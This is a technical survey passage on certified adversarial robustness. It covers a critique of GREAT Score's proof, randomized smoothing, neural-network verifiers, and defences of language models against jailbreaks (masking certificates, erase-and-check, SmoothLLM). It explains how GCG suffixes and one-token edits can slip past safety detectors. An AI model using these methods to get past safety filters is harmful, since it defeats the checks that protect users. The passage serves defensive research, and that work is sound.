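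Even if the second formula were true, it would describe how one change $\delta$, applied to every image, affects the average margin. An attacker chooses a different change for each image. The proof nevertheless concludes that no image's minimum perturbation can be smaller than the average score. For Rebuffi_extra, this would mean that every generated image withstands changes of up to 0.507. But AutoAttack left 87.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so the model fails on the other 12.8% within that distance.

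These objections come from checking the proof. There seems to be no published criticism of it, so readers may want to check the steps themselves.

The score can greatly overstate the robustness of an undefended classifier. Suppose such a classifier gives the correct class a confidence of 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01 on every image. Its score is $1.253\times 0.98\approx 1.23$, more than twice the highest uncalibrated score among the 17 defended CIFAR-10 models. Weng and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, also undefended, failed under attack at an average L2 distance of only 0.262. That network's confidences may have been lower, so the comparison is rough. But high confidence is common in undefended classifiers, and Li and colleagues' comparison excluded models with a robust accuracy of zero, so it did not test the score on the models where it is most likely to be wrong.

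Temperature gives a stronger counterexample that needs only one network. Suppose a classifier labels every generated image correctly but fails on each after a change of 0.01. Lowering the temperature moves its confidences towards 1 and 0, and its score towards 1.253. Its label for every input stays the same, so it still fails at 0.01. The theorem places no restriction on temperature, so it would certify an average distance of nearly 1.253 for this classifier.

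The calibrated scores in the paper also conflict with its attack results. If each image's score were a true lower bound, the 12.8% of images on which Rebuffi_extra fails within 0.5 could score at most 0.5. The others could score at most 1.253. The average could then be no higher than

$$0.872\times1.253+0.128\times0.5\approx1.157,$$

but the calibrated average is 1.216. Some images must have a score greater than a distance at which the model is known to fail. The same calculation exposes invalid scores for ten of the 17 models.

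Li and colleagues compared uncalibrated scores with attack distances on 20 images, using Rebuffi_extra, and every score was lower. This is weak evidence for a certificate because the attack distances are only upper bounds. Rebuffi_extra was also trained to resist attacks, so its output probably changes slowly enough near most images that a slope of 0.80 isn't badly wrong.

That may also be why the score has some value for ranking. Among models with similar slopes, a larger margin usually means a larger safe distance. The score is best treated as a heuristic for comparing models trained in similar ways, not as a bound.

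### How many images the score needs

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about sampling. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average over $n$ images is within $\epsilon$ of the average over everything the generator could produce if

$$n\ge\frac{32e\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For the paper's 500 images and 95% confidence, the guarantee allows an error of about 0.80. Every uncalibrated CIFAR-10 score in the paper is below 0.6, so the guarantee is useless at that sample size. The proof also omits the factor of 1.253, and restoring it raises the allowed error to about 1.0.

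The problem is easy to fix. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of independent values within a fixed range, gives

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}\approx0.08$$

for the same 500 images. To reach 0.08 with the original theorem, an evaluator would need about 50,000 images even without the missing factor. Li and colleagues' repeated measurements also changed little beyond 500 images, so sampling error isn't the main weakness of the score.

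An error of 0.08 is still larger than the difference of 0.027 between Gowal_extra and Rebuffi_extra. Using the same images for both models makes their comparison more precise than that error suggests, because an unusually easy sample would probably raise both scores. More images would make the average confidence margin more precise, but they would not fix the flaw in the proof.

### GF-Score and differences between classes

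An average over all images can hide a class on which the model is especially weak. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) therefore calculates GREAT Score separately for each class. The average of the class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class, exactly equals the overall score. The paper also reports the lowest class score, the gap between the highest and lowest, a Gini coefficient, and an average reduced by half the gap. The Gini coefficient measures inequality relative to the average and is zero when all classes score the same.

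Shah and colleagues applied these measures to 17 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" had the highest in ten. Augustin2020 scored 0.652 on automobiles and 0.218 on cats. This pattern across different training methods suggests that some classes are inherently harder, perhaps because cats and dogs look alike. Low confidence and ordinary mistakes also reduce a class's average, so the scores alone can't distinguish them from low robustness.

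Shah and colleagues also report a tension between robustness and fairness, because models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between classes. Their Gini coefficients show the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-10, the model with the highest average score (0.526) had the lowest coefficient (0.105), while a model with an average of only 0.126 had the highest (0.327). On ImageNet, the model with the highest average also had the lowest coefficient, and the model with the lowest average had the highest. A model that scores close to zero on every class can't have a large gap, so some of the reported tension may come from measuring inequality as an absolute difference.

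Shah and colleagues calibrate the scores without attacks by choosing the temperature at which the scores best match the models' ranking by accuracy on unaltered images. They report that this raised the correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, but the calibrated scores in their appendix give a correlation of about 0.52, lower than before calibration. The cause of the discrepancy isn't clear.

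For ImageNet, Shah and colleagues report an increase from 0.90 to 1.00, which involved swapping the order of two models whose uncalibrated scores were 0.444 and 0.446. They used a temperature of 0.10, low enough to push many of the confidences towards 0 or 1. As the temperature approaches zero, every correctly classified image gets the maximum score, so the average approaches ordinary accuracy times 1.253. A good ranking at a low temperature may therefore show only that the more accurate of these five models are also more robust. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship might not hold between very different kinds of model.

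GF-Score improves on the original sampling theorem by using Hoeffding's inequality. For ten classes with 1,000 images each, all ten scores are within 0.069 of their true averages with 95% confidence. For 1,000 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, the same formula gives an error bound of about 0.41, so a very low score for one class could be partly due to chance.

GF-Score takes its claim that the class scores are certified directly from GREAT Score, without a new proof, so the claim has the same gap. The lowest class score is an average of confidence margins for one class, though Shah and colleagues describe it as a level of robustness guaranteed for every class. Even a valid bound on that average would not guarantee robustness for each image in the class. GF-Score can help an evaluator decide which classes to attack first, but it doesn't certify any of them.

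### SynBench and pretrained representations

Developers often reuse a large pretrained model for several tasks. The model converts an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a smaller classifier trained on top takes as input. GREAT Score can't evaluate the pretrained model before the classifier exists, because there are no class confidences.

*SynBench* (2022) evaluates the representations with synthetic data drawn from a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of overlapping clouds of normally distributed points. The advantage of such data is that the best possible classifier is known. For two equally likely clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction and centres $2m$ apart, the best boundary lies halfway between them. If an attacker may move each point by $\epsilon$, its accuracy is

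$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m=2\sigma$, accuracy is 97.7% without an attack and 84.1% when $\epsilon=\sigma$.

The pretrained model then converts the synthetic points into representations, and the evaluator compares the robustness-accuracy tradeoff curves before and after the conversion. The score is a ratio of the areas under the two curves. For several pretrained vision transformers, the score matched the performance of linear classifiers trained on their representations for real tasks.

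SynBench estimates and ranks the quality of representations. It doesn't prove a safe distance for a classifier later built on them, since real images don't follow Gaussian distributions and the classifier may be badly trained. It also requires continuous inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to a language model that takes discrete tokens as input.

### Attack-free scores for language models

Applying a confidence margin to free-text answers requires a judge that returns a probability instead of a verdict. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses such a judge to evaluate vision-language models, which answer prompts that include both text and an image. For each answer, it takes the judge's probability that the answer is non-toxic, subtracts the probability that it is toxic, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. It then averages the results over either generated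 images or paraphrased prompts.

The resulting order matched attack results for three open-weight models:

| Model | Image score | Success rate of image attack | Text score | Success rate of text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

The score correctly reversed LLaVA's rank between the two kinds of attack, and computing it was about 2 to 30 times faster than running the attacks. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so one match could easily happen by chance. The scores were less accurate when comparing groups of images on LLaVA. Of four groups of generated faces, the pictures of men had the lowest score, 0.197, which should mean that attacks on them succeed most often, but they had the lowest attack success rate, 52.2%.

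Li and colleagues also scored Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which lets users choose how much harmful content to block. The score was 0.247 with blocking off and between 1.193 and 1.245 with it on. They counted a blocked request as zero toxicity, so the rise shows that the filter caught many of the prompts in their sample. The scores don't measure how hard it would be to find a prompt or image that gets past the filter.

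They claim that the scores are certificates for L2 changes to the image or to a numerical encoding of the prompt. The theorem uses one average score as the safe distance for every prompt that starts with a non-toxic answer. An average can't justify this, because a prompt whose answer the judge rates 51% likely to be non-toxic would get the same distance as one rated at 99%. A distance between encoded prompts would also be hard to interpret as a number of changed words.

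The image attack doesn't test the claimed distances either. It could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, which allows an L2 change of about 24 on a 224 by 224 colour image, while the highest average score among the three models was 0.577. The attack results support using Retention Score to rank these models, but not to certify their robustness.

For models that take only text, *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) measures the margin in refusal scores on synthetic prompts. The paper evaluates eight language models on ethics, safety, misuse, robustness and privacy. Its ranking was consistent with an attack-based ranking from the TrustLLM benchmark, and the method was five to eight times faster than traditional evaluation. All eight models did worse on robustness and privacy than in the other areas, and larger models were not always better.

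This makes GRE Score another candidate for quick comparisons. Li and colleagues also call it a textual robustness certificate, which is a much stronger claim. A model can refuse a prompt with high confidence but comply after a small rewording. To rule this out, a certificate needs a proven limit on how fast the refusal score can change as the prompt changes. If GRE Score takes that limit from the same lemma as GREAT Score and doesn't add noise to the prompts the model reads, its proof has the same gap.

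## How randomized smoothing turns sampling into a proof

Neither CLEVER nor GREAT Score provides a certificate, because neither proves a limit on how fast the model's output can change near an input. Such a limit can be proved by working through the network's arithmetic, but this is feasible only for fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to the input many times and averages the results. The noise limits how fast the average can change, so the proof works for a network of any size, but it applies only to the averaged model, not the original.

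### Proofs from the network's own arithmetic

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network satisfies a property on a set of inputs, such as "every image within an L-infinity distance of 1/255 of this one gets the same label". *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact verifiers from conservative ones. An exact verifier determines whether any input in the set violates the property. A conservative verifier either proves that none does or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the property holds.

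Most verifiers start with bound propagation. They take the range of each input value and work out, layer by layer, what range each unit's output must lie in. If the margin between the correct class and every other class stays above zero, no input in the set changes the label. The computed ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so any resulting proof is valid.

Take a toy network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a margin of

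$$1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting both maximums gives a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. But the two terms can't both be 1, and the true minimum is 0.5. A verifier can prove this by splitting the range at zero. For positive $x$ the second term is 0, so the margin is at least 0.5, and the negative half works the same way. Linear bounds prove the same minimum here without a split. On this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. The $x$ terms cancel when these bounds are added, so the two ReLU terms sum to at most 1.

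Larger networks usually need both techniques. Repeated splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, combines it with linear bounds. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), another tool, PyRAT, always reaches a true or false result on ReLU networks "given enough time". That time can be very long, because every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative may need a split, and 100 such units allow up to $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$.

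*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems, and the problems give an idea of the network sizes within reach. The largest network was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. It had only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel, and their inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved all 18. Parameter count can also be a misleading guide to difficulty, because some of the other large networks had only two or five input values, which makes the set of inputs much easier to cover.

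Transformers on the list were far smaller. The two standalone vision transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one kind of normalization layer because transformers are hard to verify. An 8-billion-parameter language model is more than 100,000 times as large.

Besides size, prompt length is an obstacle. Slope bounds for attention get looser as prompts get longer, some with the square of the number of tokens, and Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, consider them vacuous for prompts of several thousand tokens. A verifier also needs the property written as a condition on the network's numerical outputs, which is easy for "the correct class scores highest" but not for "the answer is not harmful." In addition, a language model feeds each token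 it picks back in as input, so the proof would have to cover every answer it could write.

Even a finished proof can depend on how the computer rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones, so an input very close to a class boundary can get a different label from the one in the proof. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one. It also accepts tools that do not offer proofs, such as SobolBox, which reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound.

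### The Gaussian radius

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, and it works with any base model $f$ that assigns labels to images. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs $f$ on the noisy image, and repeats this with new noise. The smoothed model $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and $f$ classifies at least a share $p > 1/2$ of noisy copies of the image $x$ as A. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, the noisy copies cluster around $x+\delta$ instead of $x$, and we need to know how far the share classified as A can fall.

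Cohen and colleagues answer it by finding the worst possible base model. Some noisy images $z$ become more likely after the attacker's change and others less likely, by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x+\delta}{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x}=\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{\top}(z-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst base model outputs A on the images with the lowest ratios, since these become rarest after the change. It therefore outputs A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and B on the other.

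The share $p$ fixes where the boundary lies. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary must be at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The attacker moves the centre of the bell curve towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, and the share of A answers falls to

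$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that the expression in brackets must be positive. The certified radius is therefore

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. An attacker who changes the image by 0.4 can lower the share of A answers to 68% at worst, so the label stays the same. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16.

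The argument assumes nothing about $f$ except the share $p$, so it holds even if $f$ has millions of parameters, steep slopes or masked gradients. It also avoids the gap in GREAT Score's proof, because the noise and the attacker both act on the pixels.

For more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove a radius of $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Their algorithm treats all classes other than the top one as a single class, which gives the two-class formula again. This is simpler but can give a smaller radius than the full formula. If the top class has 60% of the answers and two others have 20% each, the full formula gives a radius of $0.55\sigma$ and the two-class formula gives $0.25\sigma$. The algorithm returns no certificate if it can't show that one class has more than half the answers.

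### What sampling can establish

The evaluator can't compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so they must estimate it from samples without overstating it. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. They then classify 100,000 new copies and compute a lower confidence limit for that class's share, using the Clopper-Pearson method described earlier for attack results. They set the failure probability $\alpha$ to 0.001, so there is at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed model isn't robust.

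The best possible outcome is that all $n$ copies get the same label. Even then the true share might be slightly below 1. The lower limit is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest radius that $n$ copies can ever certify is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on the share | Certified radius |
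|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each row uses ten times as many copies as the one above it, and each increase adds less to the radius than the one before. A radius of 3 at this noise level would take about seven billion copies. A classifier that gave the same label to every possible image would be robust at any distance, but the method could still certify only a radius of 1.91 from 100,000 copies.

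This ceiling matters mainly for very stable images. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 1.15, and knowing that the true share is exactly 99% would raise it only to 1.16. More samples would hardly help in this case, and a larger radius would require a base model that handles noise better.

Certification still takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each, or about 15 hours in total. According to Delattre and Cao, certification usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input.

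### What the certificate covers

The certificate means that the smoothed model's label doesn't change within the radius. It doesn't mean that the label is right, so Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The certificate also doesn't cover the base model, which might still change its label after a tiny alteration to the image if someone runs it without the noise.

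In practice, the smoothed model can only be approximated, because each prediction uses a limited number of copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and the accuracy was 65%, but the procedure declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%. An attacker can exploit this near the edge of the certified radius, where the top class may have only slightly more than half the votes. An alteration that the certificate covers can then still make the procedure abstain most of the time. Abstaining is safer than giving a wrong label in many systems, but both are problems for a car that needs to classify a road sign.

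The failure probability $\alpha$ applies to each image separately. Across 500 images with a 0.1% chance of error each, the expected number of unjustified certificates is at most 0.5. This is negligible when estimating an average, but someone relying on a single certificate might want a lower $\alpha$. Lowering it has little downside, and certified accuracy in the paper's experiments was not very sensitive to it.

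The distance is L2, and the radii are small for large images. A radius of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour image allows every value to change by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The alteration that turned the panda into a gibbon has an L2 size of about 2.7, so a certificate would need a radius of nearly 3 to cover it. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Certified radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy at that radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
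|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2 with $\sigma=0.5$. With its standard 100,000 samples, nothing above 1.91 is possible at that noise level, so the entry is probably a misprint.)

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, which is why accuracy on unaltered images falls from 67% to 44%. The base model also has to classify images containing noise that ordinary photographs don't have, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Delattre and Cao describe a later approach that puts an existing diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an unchanged classifier. The certificate remains valid because the proof holds for any base model, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

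Smoothing can certify larger radii than deterministic methods. Delattre and Cao put the largest certified radii at about 3 for smoothing and about 0.5 for networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant.

### Masking and replacing tokens

Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so smoothing a text model requires a different way to alter the input at random. Chen and colleagues analyse two, which they call kernels. Both replace each token independently with probability $\beta$. The masking kernel replaces it with a special mask token, and the uniform kernel with another token picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

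The base model is a safety detector whose output $f$ ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed score $g(x)$ is the average of $f$ over randomly altered copies of the prompt $x$, and the system blocks the prompt if $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The attacker changes $d$ tokens of a harmful prompt, trying to bring its score below $\tau$. A certificate proves that no change to $d$ tokens can bring the score that low.

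This covers replaced tokens but not added ones. To cover attacks that append a suffix, Chen and colleagues pad the prompt with 50 arbitrary tokens, so that adding a suffix amounts to replacing some of the padding.

The guarantee applies to the detector's average output over random maskings of the prompt. A defence that masks the prompt once and runs the detector once needs less computation, but its verdict depends partly on the random mask, even for a prompt with a certificate.

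### The worst detector as a knapsack problem

To find the lowest score an altered prompt could have, Chen and colleagues again look for the worst base model that fits the evaluator's measurements. They treat this as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing which items to pack into a bag of limited size.

Every possible altered copy $z$ is an item in a knapsack problem. Its weight is the probability that the kernel produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that the kernel produces it from the attacker's prompt. Packing an item means that the detector classifies that copy as harmful. The total weight of the packed items must equal the measured score $g(x)$, written $p_A$. Their total value is the score of the attacker's prompt, and the worst detector makes that score as low as possible.

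If items can be split, which corresponds to a detector that may give scores between 0 and 1, the solution is to pack the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first until the bag is full. The Gaussian proof used the same rule to assign class A to the noisy images with the lowest density ratios, and Chen and colleagues show that their method reproduces the result of Cohen and colleagues exactly.

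With masking, each copy's ratio is either 1 or 0. If the kernel masks all $d$ positions that the attacker changed, which happens with probability $\beta^d$, the copy looks the same whichever prompt it came from, so its ratio is 1. Every other copy shows at least one original token that the attacker removed, so the attacker's prompt can never produce it and its ratio is 0.

The worst detector puts as much of its score as possible on the copies with ratio 0. They have a total weight of $1-\beta^d$, and all the score packed there disappears when the attacker changes the prompt. Only what is left over survives:

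$$g(x_{\text{adv}})\;\ge\;\max\{\,p_A-(1-\beta^d),\;0\,\}.$$

Suppose that the kernel masks each token with probability 0.25 and that the smoothed score on the original prompt is 0.99.

| Tokens changed | Chance that the kernel masks them all | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0 |

A single changed token cuts the guaranteed score from 0.99 to 0.24. Improving the detector can't help much, because the guaranteed score never exceeds $\beta^d$. Even a perfect score of 1 on the original prompt would guarantee only 0.25 after one change.

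The uniform kernel looks more promising than masking in theory. Its random replacements can turn any prompt into any other of the same length, so no copy has a ratio of exactly 0, and a score of exactly 1 on the original prompt would guarantee a score of 1 on every altered one. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the same $p_A$, the uniform kernel's certified radius is never smaller than masking's, and that the two radii converge as the vocabulary grows.

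For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the two kernels' guarantees are already almost equal. With $\beta=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the guarantee after one change is 0.24001 with random words and 0.24 with masking. To exceed masking's maximum of 0.25, the evaluator would have to show that the true score is within about 0.000008 of 1. At 99.9% confidence, this would require roughly 880,000 altered copies, and the detector would have to flag all of them. In practice, the choice between the kernels depends more on how well the detector works on text with masks or random words, and in Chen and colleagues' measurements masking sometimes had the larger radius.

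### The radius depends on the threshold

Because the guaranteed score falls so quickly, the certified radius depends heavily on where the user sets $\tau$. For the masking kernel it is

$$d_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1-p_A+\tau)}{\log\beta}\right\rfloor,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Keep the detector, the prompt, the masking probability and the score of 0.99 exactly as they were. A threshold of 0.5 gives a radius of 0 tokens, 0.2 gives 1, 0.05 gives 2 and 0.005 gives 3. A reader who learns only that a detector has "a certified radius of 3" therefore knows very little.

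A low threshold makes the system more likely to block harmless prompts. At 0.05, it blocks a prompt if the detector flags as few as one in 20 of its masked copies. Chen and colleagues worded their detector's instructions so that it raised no false alarms on ordinary requests from several datasets, which supports using a low threshold for such requests. The detector may still raise false alarms on other harmless prompts, such as a history student's question about explosives.

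A low threshold also requires more samples. If the detector answers only yes or no, establishing a score of at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes 688 masked copies, all flagged as harmful. But if the threshold is 0.005 and an attacker lowers the score to the worst case of 0.0056 by changing three tokens, the system would need on the order of 100,000 copies of that one prompt to distinguish the two numbers reliably. If the detector is a large language model, each copy requires a full run of the model.

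Some properties need a high threshold, and masking can't provide it. Chen and colleagues consider certifying that a model won't begin its answer with "sure", the opening that many jailbreaks aim for. They set the threshold for this at $1-1/|\mathcal V|$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens this is 0.99997. Since the guarantee can't exceed $\beta^d$, the kernel would have to mask practically the whole prompt before even one changed token could be certified. (An attacker could also aim for a different opening.)

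With a threshold of 0.5, more masking would increase the certified radius if the detector's score stayed the same. At $\beta = 0.9$ and a score of 0.99, the radius would be 6 tokens. But the detector would receive only about two words of a 20-word request, and it could keep such a high score on harmful prompts only by classifying almost everything as harmful. Chen and colleagues similarly note that as $\beta$ approaches 1, harmful and harmless prompts produce the same masked copies, so the smoothed detector gives both the same score.

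### What "black-box tight" means

Chen and colleagues call their bound black-box tight, meaning that no method can prove a higher guarantee from the detector's score $p_A$ alone, because some detector with that score does fall to the bound. Cohen and colleagues prove the equivalent for images. For any change longer than the certified radius, some base model with the measured shares has a smoothed label that flips.

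Such a detector is easy to describe for masking. Chen and colleagues give the example of changing one token to turn "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". Suppose the detector always flags copies in which "bomb" is visible. With $\beta=0.25$, those copies contribute 0.75 to the score. To reach 0.99, the detector must also flag nearly all the copies in which the last word is masked. The cake request produces those same copies a quarter of the time, so its score is 0.24, which equals the bound.

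The example also shows that a guarantee can require a detector to flag harmless requests. A sensible detector might flag the request only when the word "bomb" is visible. Its score would then be 0.75 and the guarantee after one change would be 0, which is right, because the changed request is harmless. With the higher score of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.2, the certificate would be mathematically correct, but it would guarantee that the system blocks a request for a cake recipe.

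The certificate is tight given the information the method uses, but a particular model may be more robust than its certificate shows. Two detectors with the same score of 0.99 get the same certificate, even if one would keep a score of 0.9 after any rewording with the same meaning and the other's score would drop sharply after one changed word. Telling them apart requires more information than that score.

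Chen and colleagues use one such fact, that some detectors answer only 0 or 1. For these detectors, items can't be split, so the problem becomes a 0-1 knapsack, which takes more computation to solve. The resulting bound is never worse, because yes-or-no detectors are a subset of all detectors, but this argument doesn't show that the bound is strictly better, as they claim. They also suggest adding a limit on the base model's slope, but for a transformer that limit is just as hard to prove as it was without smoothing.

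## Certificates offered for language and vision-language models

The masking certificate guarantees almost nothing once an attacker can change three or four tokens. The guarantees claimed for several other language-model certificates are stronger, some because they cover only added text or only changes to an image, and SmoothLLM's because it depends on an assumption about the attack. For two recent methods, the published proof doesn't support the claimed radius.

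### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a procedure that runs a safety detector on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum of $d$ tokens. The procedure labels the prompt as harmful if the detector flags any of these $d+1$ texts.

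Suppose the detector flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Deleting as many tokens as the suffix contains leaves $P$, so $P$ is one of the texts the detector checks. The procedure therefore flags $P+\alpha$, whatever tokens the suffix contains. With $d=20$, 21 runs of the detector cover all of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes.

Write $D(P)$ for the probability that the detector flags $P$, and $E(P+\alpha)$ for the probability that erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt. Averaging over a population $H$ of harmful prompts gives

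$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[E(P+\alpha)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[D(P)]\qquad\text{for every }|\alpha|\le d.$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the detector flags clean harmful prompts, so an evaluator can compute the certified rate without running an attack or adding noise. Kumar and colleagues tested two detectors on prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a detector, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all of 120 test prompts. These are also the certified rates, whatever the value of $d$.

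The certificate can't correct for harmful requests that the detector misses. A detector that catches all 120 test prompts could still miss up to 2.5% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. DistilBERT was trained and validated on the other 400 AdvBench prompts, so the test also provides little evidence about requests written in a different style.

Still, erase-and-check is a large improvement over the detector alone. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT directly, 20-token suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero. Erase-and-check with $d=20$ would catch all of those requests.

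This guarantee is much stronger than masking's because erase-and-check needs only one flagged text, while a smoothed detector needs a high average over many altered copies. The guarantee also relies on the attacker leaving the original request $P$ intact. If the attacker replaces a word of $P$ instead of adding one, deleting words can't restore $P$, and the proof doesn't apply.

### The cost of covering insertions

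An attacker may also insert a block of text in the middle of a request, or scatter extra tokens throughout it. The same proof works if the procedure tries every deletion that could undo the attack, but the number of texts grows quickly. For a received prompt of 50 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
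| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| In any positions | about 114 trillion |

False alarms also increase, because a harmless prompt passes only if the detector passes every shortened version of it. If the detector had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each text, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on 2% of harmless prompts and 811 checks on 56%. But the shortened texts overlap heavily, so the errors are not independent and the false alarm rate should grow more slowly.

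In the suffix setting with $d=20$, Llama 2 passed 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%. For insertions, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only on blocks of up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT passed 118 of 120 harmless prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens, taking 0.3 seconds per prompt. Its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts, which probably helped. For scattered tokens, DistilBERT's time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds with two added tokens to 28 seconds with six.

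Some false alarms follow from the threat model itself. Erase-and-check flags the harmless question "How do I make a bomb disposal robot?" because deleting the last two words leaves a request that a detector should flag. The procedure has to treat "disposal robot" as a possible attacker's suffix. The harmless test prompts came from ChatGPT and may have included few cases like this.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened texts. This detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts, but it has no certificate. When the suffix has 20 tokens and $d$ is 20, only one shortened text is free of the suffix, and the random selection includes it 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore have come from texts that still contained part of the suffix. Damaging an attack string apparently often stops the attack, and SmoothLLM uses this effect as a defence.

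### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that GCG suffixes are fragile. The suffixes succeeded on 98% of prompts for the open-weight model Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, also open-weight. Randomly changing 10% of the suffix characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for some types of change.

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the entire prompt and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge assigns $J(Q_j)=1$ if the answer to copy $Q_j$ is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. The defence then takes a vote:

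$$V=\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(Q_j)>\gamma\right].$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is normally one half. SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that agree with the vote, so if the judge labels the answers correctly, the user receives a harmful answer only when more than half of them are harmful.

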